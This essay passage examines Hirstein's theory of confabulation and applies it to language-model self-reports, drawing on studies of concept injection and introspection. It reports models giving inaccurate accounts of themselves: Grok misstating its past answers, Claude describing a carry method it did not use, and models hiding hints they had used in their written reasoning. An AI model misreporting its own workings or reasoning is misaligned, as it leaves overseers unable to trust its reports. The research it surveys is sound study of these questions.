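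Later research shows that this does not hold for everyone. In *Unawareness for motor impairment and distorted perception of task difficulty*, Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala asked stroke patients with a weak or paralysed arm to rate their own abilities and to say which of two everyday tasks, one one-handed and one two-handed, would be easier for them. About 21% of the patients overrated their abilities but judged the tasks as if they knew about the bad arm, and 6% did the reverse. In *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025) describe a woman who told her doctor that she believed she was paralysed because he thought so, and soon afterwards said that she did not believe it. Hirstein's second condition, belief, fits Ramachandran's patients well, but in cases like hers it is unclear what the patient believes.

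### Two failures

Hirstein proposes that confabulation requires two failures. First, a system for perception or memory breaks down. Then the brain's executive processes, which check and correct thoughts, fail to reject what the damaged system produces. The first failure is not enough by itself, since many patients with damage to the hippocampus or other parts of the temporal lobes have serious amnesia but freely admit that they cannot remember.

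A patient with only the first kind of damage may come up with a false memory, as everyone sometimes does. But the checking processes still work, so the patient realises the memory is unreliable and says "I don't know". A patient with both kinds of damage accepts whatever comes to mind.

Hirstein locates the checking mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes. Some of his best evidence comes from people with a burst or swollen artery near this region, who confabulate much as Korsakoff's patients do. Scientific American's *Is Your Brain Lying to You?* describes an experiment by Armin Schnider that also supports him. Participants looked for one kind of picture, such as aeroplanes, in the first round and another, such as baby carriages, in the second. Confabulating patients kept responding to the earlier targets, and scans showed damage in a neighbouring part of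 the frontal lobes. Amnesic patients without damage there did not make this mistake. This is good evidence for a separate checking process in memory, but it does not show that the same process fails in people who deny blindness or paralysis.

Someone who denies being paralysed may be sensible about everything else. Hirstein suggests that the brain has several checking processes, each for certain kinds of information, and that one can fail while the others work. He also notes that many confabulators show unusually weak bodily arousal. People may need to feel uneasy before they take a doubt seriously, which would explain why these patients stay calm when others contradict them.

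### Counting confabulations

To measure confabulation, Hirstein and his colleagues compared how often people give a wrong answer with how often they admit that they do not know:

**confabulation index = wrong answers / ("don't know" answers + wrong answers)**

Suppose two people each answer ten questions and get four right. Of the other six, the first person says "I don't know" to five and gets one wrong, for an index of 1/6, or about 0.17. The second says "I don't know" to one and gets five wrong, for an index of 5/6, or about 0.83. They know the same amount, but the second is far less willing to admit ignorance.

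The researchers used the index with two split-brain patients. An experimenter held up an object either in the patient's left visual field, where only the right hemisphere could see it, or behind the patient's head, where neither could. The patient then tried to name it. Both patients were about twice as likely to confabulate when the right hemisphere could see the object. They also rated their confidence after each answer, which helped separate confabulations from guesses. They were significantly less confident when neither hemisphere could see the object.

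Hirstein suggests that the right hemisphere passes on a feeling of having the answer without the answer itself. Deeper connections that survive the surgery can carry emotional information. When a picture of Hitler was shown to another split-brain patient's right hemisphere, the patient could not name him but said that the man had done something bad. That case also suggests another explanation, that a vague impression of the object may have tempted the two patients to guess.

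The result does not fit easily with Hirstein's later theory. He suggests that cutting the connections between the left and right orbitofrontal areas may have the same effect as damaging the areas themselves. But the surgery had not destroyed the patients' ability to admit ignorance. The index cannot be higher than 1, so if it roughly doubled, they must have said "I don't know" to about half or more of the hidden objects they failed to name.

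### Self-deception

People without neurological disorders also believe things they should know better than to believe. Hirstein describes a doctor who has symptoms that he would immediately recognise as terminal cancer in a patient. He attributes each one to some minor ailment and believes he is well. This is puzzling because someone who deceives another person normally knows the truth. If the doctor deceives himself in the same way, he must believe both that he has cancer and that he does not.

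The philosopher Alfred Mele avoids the contradiction by arguing that the self-deceiver holds only the comforting belief and protects it by ignoring or misreading the evidence. Hirstein asks how the self-deceiver knows which evidence to avoid. He answers that the brain can represent the truth in what he calls analog form, as a map does, without forming an explicit belief about it. People who walk into their office every day may never have formed the belief that there is no chasm in the floor, but they represent the floor as solid and would be astonished to find one. A self-deceiver has an explicit belief that conflicts with such a representation. The idea works well for rooms and limbs but is less convincing for the doctor, because knowing that certain symptoms together mean cancer is explicit medical knowledge.

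In *Brain Fiction*, Hirstein also writes that self-deceivers have working checking processes but bypass them. Langdon's *Confabulation and delusion* (2009) describes the checking as directed away from the invented content. This would explain why self-deceivers seem less at ease than patients. When Hirstein's team asked split-brain patients whether they were sure of a confabulated answer, the patients immediately said "yep" or "positive". Hirstein expects that a man deceiving himself about his wife's affair would pause or become defensive, though he reports no experiment on this. If he is right, many self-deceivers do not clearly meet his sixth condition, confidence. Some of Fiala and Nichols' hesitant confabulators also fail to meet it. Levy adds in his 2005 review of *Brain Fiction* that Hirstein never explains whether self-deception needs both the conflicting representation and the bypassed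 check, or only one of them.

### One failure, two or several

Levy thinks the theory has "a stage too many". Many confabulations are so plausible that a stranger would believe them, so there is no reason to think that anything went wrong when the patient produced them. Even the wildest stories may be of a kind that healthy brains produce all the time and then discard. If so, patients who confabulate fail only to check the stories their brains produce.

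This objection works against a theory in which the first failure is in the process that generates explanations. It is weaker against Hirstein's 2009 version, in which the patient first loses a source of knowledge, because a Korsakoff's patient has clearly lost one even if his storytelling is normal.

Levy also doubts that checking always fails. A split-brain patient may be explaining himself just as everyone does, except that he lacks a crucial piece of information. This explanation fits the chicken shed case well, but it cannot fully explain confabulation about memory, because other amnesic patients also lack the information and admit it.

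His doubt about separate checking processes is harder to answer. A blind woman who believes she can see should also expect to read, recognise faces and avoid the furniture. If only her process for checking vision has failed, the rest of her reasoning should still reveal the mistake. Hirstein also mentions the possibility that the executive processes try to check every conscious thought but succeed only with some. This does not explain why they miss something so obvious.

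Levy concludes that the syndromes are too different to share one explanation, and Langdon also doubts that a single checking mechanism unites them. Research on denial of paralysis supports both views. Langer and Bogousslavsky find that each proposed explanation accounts for some of the facts, and think several causes probably work together. They also discuss a theory of delusion much like Hirstein's, in which one deficit produces a strange experience and another leaves the patient unable to reject a bad explanation of it, and they ask what causes the second deficit. Hirstein's distinction between having a baseless thought and failing to reject it remains useful, even if patients fail to reject such thoughts for different reasons.

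### Does the definition fit?

Hirstein's definition could be right even if his theory about the brain is wrong, but Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that the definition is wrong. His first objection is that someone who suspects for no good reason that their claim is ill-grounded still meets the fourth condition, because they do not know that it is. Hirstein could easily answer this by requiring instead that the person does not even believe that the claim is ill-grounded.

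The fifth condition causes more trouble. Bernecker argues that people should know something only if they can know it, and the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study could not tell by introspection that position had influenced them. Hirstein can reply that he means "should" in the sense that a car in optimal working order should move down the road, a comparison Murray and Finocchiaro quote in *These Confabulations Are Guaranteed to Improve Your Marriage!* A broken car should move in this sense even though it cannot. But the shoppers' brains were not broken, and a healthy brain does not detect such influences. Either the shoppers were not confabulating, which would surprise most people who use the word, or the fifth condition is too strict.

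Bernecker mainly objects to the third condition, that confabulations are ill-grounded. He imagines that Jill learned correctly that John F. Kennedy was assassinated in 1963. Her friends then trick her with convincing evidence that it happened in 1964. If she keeps believing the right date, she no longer has good grounds for it, but she still remembers it. Hirstein's definition seems to count her as confabulating if she is confident and fails to notice that her belief is no longer well grounded. Bernecker also argues that some confabulations are well grounded if being well grounded only requires fitting with the person's other beliefs. He concedes that this hardly affects Hirstein, who requires a reliable process.

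On Bernecker's own account, a person remembers something only if they would not represent it now if they had not represented it in the past. Confabulations lack this link. The account handles Jill's case well but applies only to memory. A man who says that he can move his paralysed arm is not claiming to remember anything, so Bernecker's account cannot replace a definition that must also cover this man's claim.

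### Useful confabulations

Bortolotti and Cox (2009), in *'Faultless' ignorance*, object that definitions like Hirstein's emphasise only what is bad about confabulation. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, argues that confabulation can also help people gain knowledge. One of her examples is Henry, who has memory damage. He says he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. When someone asks how he can already have four children, he says he and his wife adopted them. The answer is false, but it lets him make sense of what he still remembers and keep talking to people, who may correct him.

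Healthy people may benefit in similar ways. Someone who gives a reason for a choice gives others something to question, and people who see themselves as acting for reasons tend to persist longer with their goals. In a study of graduates looking for work, those who played down how much their preferences had changed were more likely to get desirable offers. Bortolotti accepts that saying "I don't know" can invite discussion just as well, but only if listeners take it to mean that there is a reason still to find, and it does less for the speaker's sense of competence.

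These benefits don't make the claims well grounded, and Bortolotti prefers to define confabulation by its poor grounds. Hirstein could also accept many of the benefits. In 2000 he pointed out that a weather forecaster who always answered "I don't know" would soon be out of work. The benefits are a problem mainly for his view that confabulation is a malfunction. Murray and Finocchiaro argue that researchers came to see it that way only because they happened to study brain-damaged patients first. They start with healthy people, whose confabulations they attribute to properly working minds.

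The benefits also go mostly to the person who confabulates. Bortolotti describes a company director who hires Tim over Arya because of an unconscious bias. The director sincerely explains that Tim was more confident and experienced, though the two candidates were equal. She can go on thinking of herself as fair, while Arya misses out on the job and gets a false explanation.

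## What the three views ask of language models that report on themselves

A language model is a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and they answer questions about themselves as fluently as people do. Their fluency is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the training text is full of people describing their own minds, and a model can imitate those descriptions.

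Schwitzgebel's worry about unstable reports that nothing corrects applies to language models, and he has tested models for this problem himself. His doubts about phenomenology do not carry over directly, because whether models have conscious experiences is a separate question. Carruthers' theory raises the question of whether a model uses any information about itself that an outside reader of its text would lack. Researchers who experiment on models also ask this, though several start from Nisbett and Wilson rather than Carruthers. Hirstein devised his account for people, but if it is extrapolated to models, it raises the question of whether anything stops a model from answering when it has no grounds.

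### Favourite animals

In *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, Schwitzgebel (2025) asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal in ten separate chats each. The octopus was the answer in 37 of the 40 chats. He then opened three new chats with each model and asked for its second-favourite animal first. The octopus was the answer in 11 of these 12 chats. He next asked for the favourite, and eight of the answers were crows, ravens or other corvids.

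In the ten chats where the octopus had come second, Schwitzgebel asked whether the model would have chosen the octopus if he had asked for its favourite at the start. Every model answered no or probably not. Grok answered that the crow had been its "solid #1 for a long time" and that it would name the octopus zero percent of the time, though it had named the octopus in all ten chats in the first round. The other models also estimated their own answers incorrectly.

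The test is small, and not every model favours the octopus. In *AI loves octopuses*, Harrington asked 22 models for their favourite animal 113 times each, and only 37% of the answers were the octopus. But Schwitzgebel compares each model with its own earlier answers, so this variation does little to excuse Grok's poor result. A reader of his blog objected that models have no preferences to report. Schwitzgebel replied that he was asking what they would have answered, and that they could have said their answers were unstable. ChatGPT came close to this in one chat, saying it had no fixed preferences.

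David Chalmers has suggested that the speaker in a chat may be the individual conversation, not the model. A chat that begins with the second-favourite question might then create a speaker who really prefers crows. Schwitzgebel answers that such a speaker should have said that if he had asked a different question first, it would not have existed and some other speaker would have chosen the octopus. Grok instead said that it would still have chosen the crow.

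Schwitzgebel thinks people lack feedback about their own experience. A model in a new chat is in a similar position because it has no access to its answers in other chats. People can at least learn from their own behaviour over time. In a 2019 post, for example, Schwitzgebel describes learning to judge his mood by whether every song on the car radio seems bad.

Developers can give a model this kind of feedback through further training. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the answer's second character. They also trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second model predicted them, even when the second was generally more capable. The result held only on simple tasks, but it suggests that a model can learn to report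 on itself and may have some advantage over an outsider.

### What an outside reader would lack

On Carruthers's account, people have private evidence about themselves, such as their inner speech, but anyone can read a model's chat. If a model learns about itself only by reading its own text, it learns nothing that another reader couldn't learn from the same text.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that this can still be introspection. On their "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helps to cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done, and they attribute this to imitation of human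 writers. They also asked Gemini about its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. When the temperature was low, Gemini described its responses as consistent and unsurprising and correctly estimated that the setting was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as minimal introspection because the temperature influenced the estimate through the text Gemini had produced. They point out that this fits theories of human self-knowledge like Carruthers'.

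Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, makes three objections:

- A model has no lasting self to do the introspecting. It rereads the chat history at each step, but this is an external record and does not link its states as memories and desires link a person's.
- Someone who feels hungry does not have to ask "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" A model that judges temperature from text does face such a question, because another system could have written the text.
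- The lightweight account makes introspection too common, since many systems that clearly do not introspect monitor and regulate themselves.

Zakharova accepts that some people will think a momentary self could introspect, so she does not rely on the first objection alone. The second objection works well against the temperature example but would not apply to a model that used internal evidence. The third is hard to answer, because a car's low-fuel light is also an accurate report caused by the state it reports.

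Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. A model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models' reports about temperature could meet the lightweight definition but fail this one.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for such an advantage in 21 open models, whose internal workings anyone can examine. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence. The researchers took pairs of similar sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways:

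- Direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2), where P is the probability the model assigns.
- Reported preference = how strongly the model favours sentence 1 when a prompt asks, for example, which is the better English sentence.

If a model has privileged access, its reported preferences should match the preferences measured from its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random seed. Song, Mahowald and Hu found no such advantage. How well one model's reports matched another's probabilities depended on how similar the two models were, and a model's reports matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. An experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result.

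This comparison is stricter than the one in *Looking Inward*, where the two models may have differed in ways that gave each an advantage in predicting itself. But a model can answer "Which is the better English sentence?" from what it has learned about grammar, and these models mostly answered correctly. The experiment shows that they did not rely on privileged access here, but they might still use it when someone asks about their internal states.

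Both studies use a second model as the outsider. *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson* (2026), a forum post written partly by an AI system, proposes a longer-term test with outside observers. A model with lasting memory would predict its own future choices, and observers who had seen even more of its history would predict them too. Only the difference between their scores would count as evidence of privileged access. The post reports no results.

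### Injected concepts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models about internal states that he had changed himself. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, layer by layer. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, recorded the activations for text about a concept and subtracted those for comparison text. The difference is a pattern that stands for the concept. In concept injection, researchers add this pattern while the model is working on something else:

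**new activations = old activations + strength × concept pattern**

Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it noticed one. He counts an answer as introspective if it meets four criteria:

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. Internality: the state does not influence the description only through text that the model has already written. Gemini's estimate of its temperature fails here.
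4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state internally before reporting it.

The last criterion excludes a model that begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love" only because the injection makes that word more probable. Asking whether the model notices anything unusual makes this less likely, because the model has to answer yes or no before it names the word. Lindsey says this is only indirect evidence.

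Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting and naming the concept about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength. When Lindsey injected the pattern for capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Lindsey warns that the models still usually fail and may have made up other details, such as how intense the "thought" felt.

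In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's own reply, where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if he had earlier injected the pattern for bread into its activations, the model accepted the word as intended. A stranger reading the chat would see the same text in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier activations. This answers the question drawn from Carruthers better than the temperature example does. But it also shows how easily an experimenter can give a model a false belief about its intentions, if it has beliefs at all.

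Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. They left garbled answers out of these figures:

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms with no injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
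| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed wrong, they named common, concrete things, most often apples. If they could sense what the concept was, their wrong guesses should have resembled it, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal comes with an invented explanation. The comparison holds better for the invented explanation than for the signal, because the shoppers in the stocking study gave no sign of noticing any influence.

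Injection also makes models more likely to answer yes to strange questions. At one setting, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to answer yes when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on the layers where it answered yes more often about itself.

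In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that models can pass the leading tests without monitoring themselves. In one kind of test, researchers sort a model's activations into categories and ask the model to predict the category for new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input words did as well as the model. When they changed the categories so that a sentence's meaning no longer revealed its category, the model they tested did little better than always guessing the most common category.

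They accept that the injection test requires information that is not in the text, but they object that a model may detect only that something is odd. They added trials with unaltered activations and a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections. When given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

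Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model might monitor its own state without knowing what caused it. They conclude that current evidence does not establish self-monitoring, not that models lack it. They also set aside Carruthers' view because its standard is easier to meet. On that view, the apple guesses look like a familiar kind of error, in which the model has a private cue and misinterprets it.

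Work from the second half of 2026 has removed some of the simpler explanations. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) asked six smaller models which of several sentences had received an injection, so a general tendency to say yes could not help them. Models with 2 to 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) could do this reliably, while those with 1 billion did no better than chance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that the effect also survives when researchers remove the injection before asking for the report. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) judged only the first word or word fragment of each answer, so the model could not read its own answer first. It found that the model processes information about its internal state, and regulates whether to report it, before it answers. These results make it hard to dismiss the reports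 as a bias towards yes. They are weaker against Singh and colleagues' objection, because a model could locate an oddity without representing it as a state of its own.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an ordinary case in which a model's explanation is wrong. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimates the sum, while another computes its last digit, 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it.

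Claude's explanation meets some of Hirstein's six conditions for confabulation more clearly than others:

| Hirstein's condition | Claude's explanation |
|---|---|
| It is a claim | Met |
| The speaker believes it | Unclear |
| It is ill-grounded | Probably met |
| The speaker does not know this | Met, but perhaps trivially |
| The speaker should know | Unclear |
| The speaker is confident | Confident wording, but otherwise unclear |

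The explanation is false as an account of what happened inside the model. It is also probably ill-grounded, because Claude would be likely to give it whatever method it had used. One could still defend it as an answer to "How did you get that?" if the question is a request to show why 95 is right, since the schoolbook method does show that.

It is harder to judge whether Claude believes its explanation. Ramachandran tested his patients' belief by seeing whether they would give up money for it. A similar test for Claude would check whether it relies on the explanation in other tasks, such as predicting which sums it will get wrong. Claude's firm wording doesn't establish that it is confident either, because a model can learn a tone from its training text. Researchers could ask many times and see how often the explanation changes, but Schwitzgebel's chats suggest that a model can be consistent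 within a conversation and still change its answer between conversations. If a model cannot know anything, it fails to know that its claim is ill-grounded only in the way that a calculator does.

The condition that the speaker should know is as hard to apply to Claude as it was to the shoppers, because nothing in Claude is broken. Training gave it a way to add and a way to explain addition, apparently without any need to connect them. Defining what a model should know by what its developers intend it to know would replace the standard of a healthy mind with a standard for products.

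Claude does have something like Hirstein's check when it answers questions about the world. Anthropic found a circuit that is on by default and makes Claude say that it does not have enough information. When a question mentions something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activity that marks the name as known switches this circuit off. Claude declines to answer when asked about an unknown name, "Michael Batkin", but when researchers activated the signal for a known answer, it said that Batkin plays chess. Claude can make the same kind of error without intervention if it recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The signal resembles the feeling of having an answer that may have misled Hirstein's split-brain patients.

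Anthropic does not describe a similar check on Claude's explanations of its own workings. In the addition example, such a check would have made Claude say that it did not know how it got 95. The lack of a check may also affect the reasoning that models write out before they answer. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, researchers planted hints in prompts and found that models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning.

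A check can also be too strict. Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen and Llama denied noticing an injection, the odds of "yes" over "no" in the middle layers had often been 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed the "yes". Lindsey likewise found that some older Claude models did better in versions trained not to refuse requests. Hirstein's confabulation index would miss this kind of error, because a model could lower its score by saying "I don't know" even when it had the information.

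### Could models do better than people?

Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *Introspective Machines* that language models may introspect more reliably than people. They reject the objections that models merely mimic language, that their training data gives them no direct route to self-knowledge, and that later training distorts their self-reports. They suggest that models process information better than people and might develop better theories of how minds work.

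This argument is stronger if Carruthers is right, because a better interpreter could then know itself better without any special access. But an interpreter needs good evidence, and the answer "95" doesn't show how Claude reached it. A theory of mind learned from people would suggest the schoolbook method. To interpret itself better, a model would need a theory of how models work or some access to its own activations.

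Researchers can check a model's reports in ways they cannot check a person's. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of people to infer what had influenced them. With a model, researchers can record every activation behind a single answer, change some of them and ask the same question again. Singh and colleagues therefore think it realistic to expect evidence about mechanisms as well as behaviour. But recording every activation does not fully explain the answer. Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of Claude's computation even on short prompts, and people needed a few hours to understand the results for a few dozen words. Singh and colleagues also could not repeat the injection test on the Claude models that Lindsey had used, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter their activations.
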